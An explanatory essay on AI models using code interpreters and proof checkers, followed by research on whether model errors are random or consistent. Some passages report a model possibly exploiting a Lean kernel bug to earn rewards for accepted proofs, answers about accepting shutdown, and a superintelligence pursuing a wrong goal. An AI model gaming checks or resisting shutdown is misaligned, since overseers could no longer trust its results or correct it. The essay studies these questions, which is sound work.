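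Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that assigns each input a fixed but random string of m bits. A model with access to the box can look the string up, but a text-only model has to guess it, with a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of being right. So if the first model writes a given solution with probability p, the second writes it with probability p/2ᵐ. For a 128-bit string, the second probability is about 3 × 10³⁸ times smaller. A long enough string puts the text-only model below any cutoff for "practically never".

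The mathematics is fine, but a random oracle is a poor stand-in for a Python interpreter, because an interpreter only follows procedures and no procedure produces the oracle's strings. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealization of hash functions such as SHA-256, but the steps of a hash function are public and a model can work through them in text, as copies of GPT OSS 120B did with MD5. The proof shows that a model can't guess information it doesn't have, which is a better argument for giving it a tool for looking up facts than for giving it one that calculates.

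The other half of the proof also has a gap. Lin and Xu have to show that the model with tools can still do everything the text-only model could, and they say that it could just never call the tool. That is possible, but a model trained to use code may write the text-only solution so rarely that it falls below the same cutoff.

### Long computations in few tokens

Their second argument is more convincing. A loop that checks every number up to 10 million takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out the checks takes at least tens of millions. So for any token limit, there are problems whose written working won't fit but whose program will. The gap is already wide on small jobs, since a one-line program can replace the thousands of tokens that GPT-5 needed for a 15-digit product.

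This argument assumes, among other things, that the data is already in a file or follows a rule. Lin and Xu give the example of solving a large system of linear equations with a single short command. A system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients, and if they are in the prompt, the model has to copy every one into the program.

Their accounting also leaves out running time. A program that tries every order of visiting 30 cities is short, but it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe.

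The comparison also assumes that the text-only model has to use the same method as the program. One of Lin and Xu's own examples shows that it need not. The problem concerns polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, whose corners all lie on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. The model derived an equation, had Python test all 10,000 pairs, and correctly answered 940. Testing that many pairs in text would be impractical, but one can show with some calculus that the polygon exists exactly when one of the numbers is at most 5 and the other is at least 7. That gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs, in far fewer tokens than the tests would take.

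### What the experiment found

To test the theory, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to solve competition problems with a Python interpreter. They trained it on 10,000 problems and capped each response at 16,384 tokens. They compared it with a text-only model on two years of the AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and on 512 hard problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives the share of problems each model solved in a single attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

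| Test | One attempt, text only | One attempt, with code | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On the AIME, the difference after 256 attempts is only two or three problems, so the Omni-MATH result is stronger evidence. There, 15.4 percent of the problems became solvable with code and 1.8 percent stopped being solvable. These lost problems are a small practical counterpart of the gap in the proof.

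The comparison may be unfair. The text-only scores appear to come from Qwen3-8B as released, without the extra training on competition problems that the other model got. This is a bigger worry for the single-attempt scores than for the 256-attempt scores. Lin and Xu cite earlier work by Yue and colleagues, who found that such training in text improves the first attempt but does not widen the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts. The token cap also hurts the text-only model more, since it has to write out any calculation. With a higher cap, a text-only model might close some of the gap.

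Code also helped on problems that don't call for heavy computation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each Omni-MATH problem suits a standard algorithm. On the problems with the lowest ratings, the model with code still led the model without it by about nine points after 256 attempts. It often used code to try out special cases before settling on an approach.

### Search or calculation?

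Developers also report scores with and without tools for their leading models. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected results from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. The last column shows the gain from tools as a share of the questions that the model got wrong without them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Share of missed questions recovered (net) |
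|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 18% |

These scores are already out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2 with tools, and the gap between scores with and without tools may have changed.

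The gain should not all be credited to calculation. An online summary of the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Mythos Preview's tools as web search, fetching web pages, code execution, and a way of condensing the context that let the model work through up to three million tokens. Because search could turn up answers to the questions, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss them and had another model check the transcripts for answers taken from such sites.

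*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested the effect of code without search by giving seven models 1,000 competition problems, with and without a code interpreter. Average accuracy was 37.8 percent without the interpreter and 43.3 percent with it. The change ranged from a gain of 19.3 points for OpenAI's o4-mini to a loss of 1.3 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5 rose from 67.5 to 71.9 percent.

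So code alone can produce gains about as large as those on Humanity's Last Exam, at least on mathematics problems that the researchers picked because Python would help. Many questions on the exam need no calculation, so code probably helps less there. None of these results shows how much search contributes on its own.

### Skipping the tool, or using it badly

In the screws example, most of the errors came from not calling the tool. Real models also skip tool calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did so even with long addition. On Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' problems, Claude Opus 4 ran code 99.8 percent of the time and GPT-5 73.7 percent. On one hard AIME problem, Lin and Xu's model didn't call its tool in four of its 16 answers.

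Lin and Xu then adjusted the training to favor earlier calls. The model now ran code in all 16 answers to that problem, and its average number of calls on the AIME 2025 problems rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but its accuracy on them barely changed. Skipping the tool greatly reduces accuracy when the task is to compute a 15-digit product, but it matters much less when the hard part is finding an approach.

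A model can also call the interpreter and then write the wrong style of program. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When*, distinguish between using code as a calculator, for individual computations within an argument, and writing the whole problem as an algorithm. They illustrate the difference with two problems:

- To calculate 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!), a model computed the factorials and divided them. The result has 591 digits, which is too many for Python's ordinary division, and the program crashed. Canceling 800! by hand first and then multiplying what was left worked.
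- To find the first ten-digit prime in the decimals of π, a model checked one block of ten digits per call until it ran out of context. A loop that moved along one digit at a time found 5926535897, which starts at the fourth decimal place.

The direct factorial program also works if it uses `//`, Python's operator for whole-number division, so the failure is limited to how the model used Python. The model either had not learned how Python's division operators behave or failed to retrieve what it had learned.

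Xu and colleagues trained a small model (1.5 billion weights) on examples of both styles, and then on a stronger model's choice between the two. After the second stage, the share of AIME 2024 answers that contained code rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and the share that contained code and were correct rose from 6.6 to 26.7 percent, or from two problems to eight. The abstract reads as though the first increase were a gain in accuracy.

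It is hard to tell how much of that came from choosing the right style, because the second stage also made the model use code more often. On MATH500, an easier set, about 91 percent of the answers with code were correct before the second stage and 90 percent after it. On the AIME, the share correct rose from two in eight to eight in 15, which is encouraging but based on very few problems.

Reasoning longer before writing code helps models with some tasks. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues inserted words such as "wait" where a model would have stopped reasoning, to make it continue. Results improved on mathematics, ordering and optimization problems, but were mixed on spatial, logical and search problems.

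### Checks in place of an argument

A program can return the right number without showing why it is correct. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that models with a code interpreter tend to accept such results without justifying them, and named this tendency tool-induced myopia. For example, a model might search numerically for the minimum of an expression and report the smallest value it found, when the problem calls for a proof that no smaller value exists.

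Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used a language model to select 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and set aside 1,000 of them for testing. To assess reasoning separately from getting the right answer, they looked only at solutions with correct final answers. They used GPT-5 to compare each model's solutions with and without a Python interpreter and pick the one with fewer errors. They also measured how many steps of a reference solution were missing, and used a separate model to score the individual steps.

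| Average over seven models | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by the judge | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Reference steps missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Step-by-step score | 76.7% | 71.1% |

Arithmetic errors became rarer with the interpreter, as one would expect. Unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions became more common in nearly all the models.

These differences are modest, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model. The judge preferred the solutions that o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 wrote with the interpreter, in Opus 4's case 58.6 percent of the time. Those two models also gained the most accuracy from it. But the step-by-step score of Opus 4, which ran code on nearly every problem, fell from 77.9 to 57.8 percent with the interpreter, the largest drop of the seven models. It also left out slightly more of the reference steps.

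For most models, the judge's preference for the solutions without code grew with the number of calls. But harder problems probably need more calls, so difficulty could explain part of the trend. A manual check found myopia in 54.3 percent of 70 solutions, all of which the automatic measures had already flagged as suspicious, so this percentage is weak evidence of how common myopia is overall.

For each pair, the polygon program evaluated the equation near the ends of two intervals and looked for a change of sign. If a curve had dipped below zero and come back up between the ends, the program would have missed both crossings. No curve does that here, but the model never showed this. Lin and Xu present the solution as a success in which the model turned an insight into a computation, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues could fairly count the missing step as myopia.

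Testing cases with code can lead a model to a wrong conclusion even when the interpreter runs every test correctly. The formula n² + n + 41 yields a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. A model that tests only those 40 cases and concludes that the formula always yields primes will be wrong, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues got GPT-4.1 to reason more fully by adding a sentence to the prompt that told it to treat code results only as hints. The judge preferred these solutions to the ones written without that sentence 52.7 percent of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent. When they trained the model on pairs of better and worse solutions, the judge preferred the new solutions 58.2 percent of the time, and accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6 percent.

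### Tasks without a short program

This approach assumes that the model can write the task as a program, which nobody can do for many tasks. GPT models did no better at DELEGATE-52's editing tasks with Python than without it, partly because a short script can't decide things like which expense category an entry belongs to.

The same difficulty arises with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model sees several coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly in a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently over repeated runs and close variants of the same task.

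Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues tested the models without tools, so cropping and enlarging the picture with code might help. But although counting the steaming mugs is trivial once they have been identified, a few lines of Python can't identify them, and the programs that do it well are themselves neural networks.

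Professional work requires many such judgments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings.

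## Proofs and software checked by machine

A Python interpreter will run any valid program, including one that tests forty cases when the problem calls for a proof. A proof checker is stricter, because it accepts an argument only if it is written out in full in a formal language and every step follows by fixed rules.

Much of the recent work with language models uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe it as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel, the part of the program that makes the final check, applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

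Here is a complete theorem with its proof, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" is true, so is "q and p". The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of an "if … then" statement is a function that turns any proof of the first part into a proof of the second. The function here takes the pair ⟨a, b⟩, where a proves p and b proves q, and returns ⟨b, a⟩. This pair is a proof of "q and p", so the kernel accepts it. If the function returned ⟨a, b⟩ instead, the kernel would reject the proof, because a proves p where a proof of q is required.

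### An unreliable author with a reliable checker

Machine-checked proofs suit language models, even though the models make mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.99. Without a checker, it will produce a flawless proof about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker tests every step and the model retries the ones that fail, it needs only about 1,010 attempts at single steps to finish a proof with no invalid steps. A model that keeps making the same mistake will never finish, but the checker won't accept a wrong proof, whereas voting can select a mistake that the model repeats.

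Checking a model's output by machine works because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. To find the factors of 8,051, a person might try one prime after another, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication. The advantage varies by task. The obvious way to check the product of two 15-digit numbers is to multiply them again, so for arithmetic a model may as well run code in the first place.

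The checker also can't make the model find a proof. Turing wanted to allow machines to give occasional wrong answers, but the checker stops these from reaching the user, who sometimes gets no answer instead.

All this assumes that the kernel is correct, but in July 2026 it had a bug in how it handled certain data types. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that relied on this bug but had no gaps marked as unproved. The developers pushed a fix one hour after somebody reported the bug, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

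According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and a single proof could have exploited both. So a second checker helps, but it helps less when someone is looking for weaknesses in both. An author is unlikely to stumble on such a bug by accident, but a model that developers reward for every accepted proof might find one.

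### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an internal model, with results on 372 of the about 4,000 mathematics problems it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computation.

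The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, about 45 percent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, but these three did not.

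This is only weak evidence that checking works, because the three withdrawals go back to a single error and a paper chosen at random had a 55 percent chance of coming without code. The way the kernel works is a stronger reason to think so. A term with the wrong sign won't match what the next step requires, so a complete formal version of the argument could not have passed.

A formal proof reduces the amount of text a reader has to check. OpenAI had released ten other results with Lean proofs in August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that someone checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. In the October release, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition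 of the function in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for rigging.

A proof checker like Lean is a much more general remedy than a built-in calculator like OccamLLM's, because its kernel can check a proof of anything an author can state in Lean's language, from number theory to the behavior of a program. A general model and a proof checker together can be exact over a very wide range of problems. But people built the checker, as they did the calculator, so this doesn't refute the claim that a network can't be exact on its own.

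### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to check that this is the statement they wanted to prove.

In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems come with Lean code. Xena found that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls impressive, rather than the conjecture itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily think it did. By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers.

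There was a similar gap in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The Lean proof establishes one counterexample, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the accompanying papers assert that there are infinitely many.

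A formal statement can also contain a mistake. Xena's example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, and the failure would reveal the mistake. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are the dangerous ones. If the author excluded zero but mistyped the conditions as n ≥ 3 and n < 3, no number would satisfy both, so the theorem would cover no cases and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

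A mathematician who knows Lean can spot such things in two lines of code, but it's much harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

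According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence that no group was left off the list, since an omission would make the theorem false. It doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it fits every group, which would make the theorem trivial.

Large proofs can be hard even to compile. Anthropic's formalization of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of code. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

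### What 123 software libraries can't do

The same method applies to software, where the statement to be proved is about what a program does on every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by fuzzing, or feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

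The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to the library. The project converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved them in Rocq, another proof checker. A typical statement is that for every input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests.

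Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are about 10⁷⁷ different inputs of just 32 bytes. A proof covers them all by reasoning about the code. For example, a loop might copy n bytes into a buffer with n slots, numbered from 0 to n − 1. The counter i starts at 0 and goes up by one after each byte, and the loop continues only while i < n. Every write therefore goes to a slot that exists, whatever n is. If the programmer had typed i ≤ n, the last write would land just outside the buffer, and the proof would fail there.

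Failed proofs can reveal bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 for each instruction. Exactness takes a lot of work here too, but much of that work happens only once, when Claude writes the proof, and the proved program runs without a language model.

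The guarantee depends on a simplified model of the computer, which leaves out multithreaded programs, code loaded while a program runs, and faulty hardware. The proofs also cover only code compiled for RISC-V processors. Most laptops use other processors, so their versions of the libraries would need separate proofs.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong results. An image library that returned a black picture for every file could satisfy a no-crash property. Some projects have proved more than the absence of crashes. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input.

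Again, "correct" means only that the program satisfies the formal statement. For a compression program, one natural requirement is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that copies its input unchanged meets that requirement without compressing anything. DELEGATE-52's round trips have the same loophole, because a model that does nothing also gives back the original.

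Anthropic's project also shows why testing is still useful after a proof. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. The proof can't establish that the description is accurate, so the project also ran 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results differed on about 850 of them, or 0.05 percent, and OpenNET reports that these were known edge cases.

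### From a request to a formal statement

Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move from writing proofs to defining what the software should do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) think this has already happened. They discuss a run in which Claude Opus 5.5, given a couple of short prompts, turned one of Anthropic's code packages into formal models and produced 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but they argue that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. A proof covers only the model and the specification, and Claude itself had written the model.

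Language models can write poor specifications. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, an article by a formal methods consultant, criticizes properties of the form "if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true". Such a property holds for any program, including a broken one, so a checker will correctly accept a proof of it.

No kernel can catch this kind of mistake, because catching it requires a comparison with what a person intended, which isn't written in a formal language. A language model can now draft the exact wording that Turing expected users to supply, but users still have to read it and know enough to notice when it's wrong.

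For many tasks, only part of the request can be stated precisely enough for a program to check. A program could confirm that every entry in Hack Club's ledger appears in exactly one of the split files, with its amount unchanged. That would catch a $41.20 entry that had become $42.10, but not printer paper filed under travel.

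## Whether capable models fail at random or in a consistent direction

When no program can check a model's work, it helps to know whether its mistakes change from run to run. If a model files a receipt for printer paper under travel in one run out of ten, a second run will probably file it correctly, and the disagreement will expose the mistake. If it files the receipt under travel every time, comparing runs won't reveal the mistake.

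Whether models fail at random or in a consistent direction affects which risks from much more capable AI deserve the most attention. A common worry is that a superintelligent system will pursue a slightly wrong goal single-mindedly enough to take extreme steps, such as overthrowing governments to make more paperclips. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this scenario assumes a very intelligent system will also be very coherent, meaning that nearly everything it does will serve one consistent goal. Humans seem to be the smartest animals, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans. He proposed a "hot mess theory" that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent. If that is right, powerful AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal steadily.

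Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey of 14 acquaintances, all with scientific training. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He also noted that smart creatures may look less coherent only because their goals are harder for people to work out.

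A less coherent system can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested measuring effectiveness by multiplying a system's capabilities by the fraction that it applies coherently. By this measure, a system with 100 units of capability that applies 30 percent of them coherently is more effective than one with 10 units that applies 90 percent. Jakub similarly objected, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence.

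### Two agents with the same error rate

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with measurements of AI models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of them. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Then

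error = bias² + variance,

and incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose two agents sort receipts into four categories, and both get 10 percent wrong. Agent A misfiles the same tenth of the receipts in the same way every time. Agent B has a 10 percent chance of misfiling any receipt, and puts it in one of the three wrong categories at random. Each answer is recorded as 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer. A misfiled receipt has an error of 2, because the answer is off by 1 for the category the agent chose and by 1 for the category it should have chosen. Both agents therefore have an average error of 0.2.

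Agent A's answers never vary, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is zero. Agent B's average answer for a receipt is 0.9 for the right category and about 0.033 for each of the three wrong ones. Its squared bias is 0.1² + 3 × 0.033², or about 0.013. The remaining 0.187 of its total error of 0.2 is variance, so its incoherence is 93 percent. A majority vote over several runs would correct most of agent B's mistakes but none of agent A's.

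This scoring method is called the Brier score. The main results in *The Hot Mess of AI* use a related measure based on logarithms of probabilities, but the overall pattern was the same with the Brier score.

### Length, size and averaging

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and a set of questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix real bugs in software projects so that the projects' tests pass. Each model attempted each question or bug 30 times.

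In all of these settings, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time they repeated a question about being disconnected.

The effect of model size was mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long a Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the questions that took the least reasoning, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On those that took the most, incoherence rose with size, because bias fell faster than variance. The larger models were more accurate on both groups. Gemma 3 also became slightly more incoherent with size on the questions that took the most reasoning, but Llama 3 didn't.

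Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. If a model's error is half bias and half variance, averaging 32 answers cuts its incoherence from 50 to about 3 percent but removes less than half of the error. They add that an agent often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

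### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions by taking many short steps downhill. Each network learned to predict the next step from the current position, with both written as digits, and then took 2,048 steps on its own.

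Incoherence rose as the networks took more steps, and increasing their size reduced bias more than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. This would be reassuring if it also held for large models, because their aims would improve faster than their ability to carry them out.

The setup makes this conclusion doubtful. The networks always used their top-ranked token, so a network would take the same path every time from the same starting point, and the variance has to come from differences between starting points. If a network always stopped halfway to the bottom of the bowl, and the starting points were spread evenly around it, the average stopping point would be the bottom. The measure would show no bias and 100 percent incoherence, although the network makes the same mistake every time.

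### What the word "incoherence" covers

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), LessWrong user RobertM objects that the paper gives "incoherence" a technical meaning but draws conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. In ordinary language, an incoherent agent works against itself. The paper's measure would also classify an agent as highly incoherent if it competently pursued a different wrong goal in each run.

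One of the paper's authors largely accepted this point in the comments, saying that "coherence" could also mean making few errors, or making related errors within a single run, and that the study had measured neither. A more precise name would be "cross-sample error-consistency". The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The researchers later revised their summary to use the term "error incoherence" and to call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures.

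RobertM also points out that incoherence describes the makeup of a model's errors, not how many there are. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, and its successor has 0.01 and 0.03. Total error has fallen from 0.20 to 0.04, but incoherence has risen from 50 to 75 percent, even though the successor is safer. By contrast, a broken model that answers "A" to everything has an incoherence of zero.

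Another author replied that the measure is meant to separate the kind of error from its frequency. This is a reasonable aim, but forecasting industrial accidents requires the frequency. If variance falls with every new model, random accidents per task should become rarer, even if they make up a growing share of failures.

RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of one in 1,000 and a bias of one in a million, and asks why anyone should feel reassured that it won't pursue goals contrary to their interests. The author answers that this would be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time, making it harder for many copies to work together towards a bad end. This answer assumes that the model's errors on test questions resemble the way it would choose goals, which the experiments don't show.

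RobertM is also right that the evidence linking model size to incoherence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but with Gemma 3 on MMLU, for example, incoherence fell as model size increased in four of the five question groups. The revised summary calls the relationship inconsistent.

### Long reasoning or hard questions

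Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why incoherence rises with the length of their reasoning. One commenter on RobertM's post thought the result was trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are random.

More frequent random mistakes don't automatically raise measured incoherence. If agent B's error rate rose from 10 to 75 percent, it would be guessing at random among the four categories, and its incoherence would fall from 93 to 50 percent. The low incoherence on short questions means the models mostly repeated the same wrong answers, which nobody could have known without running the test.

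Hägele and colleagues tried to control for question difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was nearly the same in both halves, but incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found a similar pattern on SWE-bench, using the number of actions instead of the amount of reasoning.

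This comparison controls for a question's overall difficulty, but not for its other properties. On some questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument can support several more. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model answered it. A model may also reason longer because it is already uncertain between answers.

The best evidence on whether longer reasoning makes a model's errors vary comes from changing its length deliberately. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. There is therefore little reason to think that long reasoning causes the variation, even though it predicts it.

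*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that the measure also combines failures with different causes. An agent might lose track of an instruction from much earlier in its context, fail to look up information it needed, or weigh its values badly. The post suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision. If the failure disappears, the agent had lost track of the instruction. The test is sensible, and a reminder did fix the miscounting in Serval's ledger experiment, but the post reports no results of its own.

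### Mistakes that newer models repeat

Later experiments found many errors that models repeat. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. The last column of the table shows the share of failed runs that came from tasks where the model submitted a wrong fix all five times.

| Model | Runs that fixed the bug | Average steps | Failed runs from tasks with five wrong fixes |
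|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 53.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 78.5 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 10.5 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 28.6 | 80% |

These figures set an upper limit on incoherence. If each run counts as a pass or a fail, a task that a model failed in all five runs contributes only bias. Incoherence on these tasks is therefore at most 32 percent for GPT-5 and at most 20 percent for Llama 4. Hägele and colleagues scored each unit test separately, so their figures aren't directly comparable to these.

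Mehta argues that when a model fails a task five times in a row, it usually fails in the same way each time. As evidence, the paper shows that GPT-5's wrong fixes for a task were much more alike than fixes for unrelated tasks. Some of that similarity is to be expected, because any two attempts at the same bug will tend to change the same part of the code. The paper also overstates the similarity by calling the wrong fixes nearly identical, since their code tokens overlapped by only 36 percent on average. Faulty tasks may also explain some repeated failures, since eight of the 50 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run.

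The results partly agree with *The Hot Mess of AI*. Repeated wrong fixes were more common where runs were short, although the correlation was weak (−0.26). GPT-5 took the fewest steps and often repeated its failures, while Gemini took the most steps and repeated its failures least often.

Mehta also gave the models bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix. The models changed the code anyway in 60 to 90 percent of runs. This is a consistent tendency to make changes when none are needed, but hardly a goal. It may come from training on tasks where there was always something to fix.

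Models repeat their errors even more on short factual tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, using tools to search and read a small set of documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B, but 61 percent of its errors were on questions where it gave a wrong answer and took nearly the same steps every time, compared with 25 percent of Llama's. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models. Their accepted answers were right 87 to 88 percent of the time, but about four in ten questions went unanswered. Some of the repeated errors were correct answers that the scoring rejected, such as "Pasek and Paul" when the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul".

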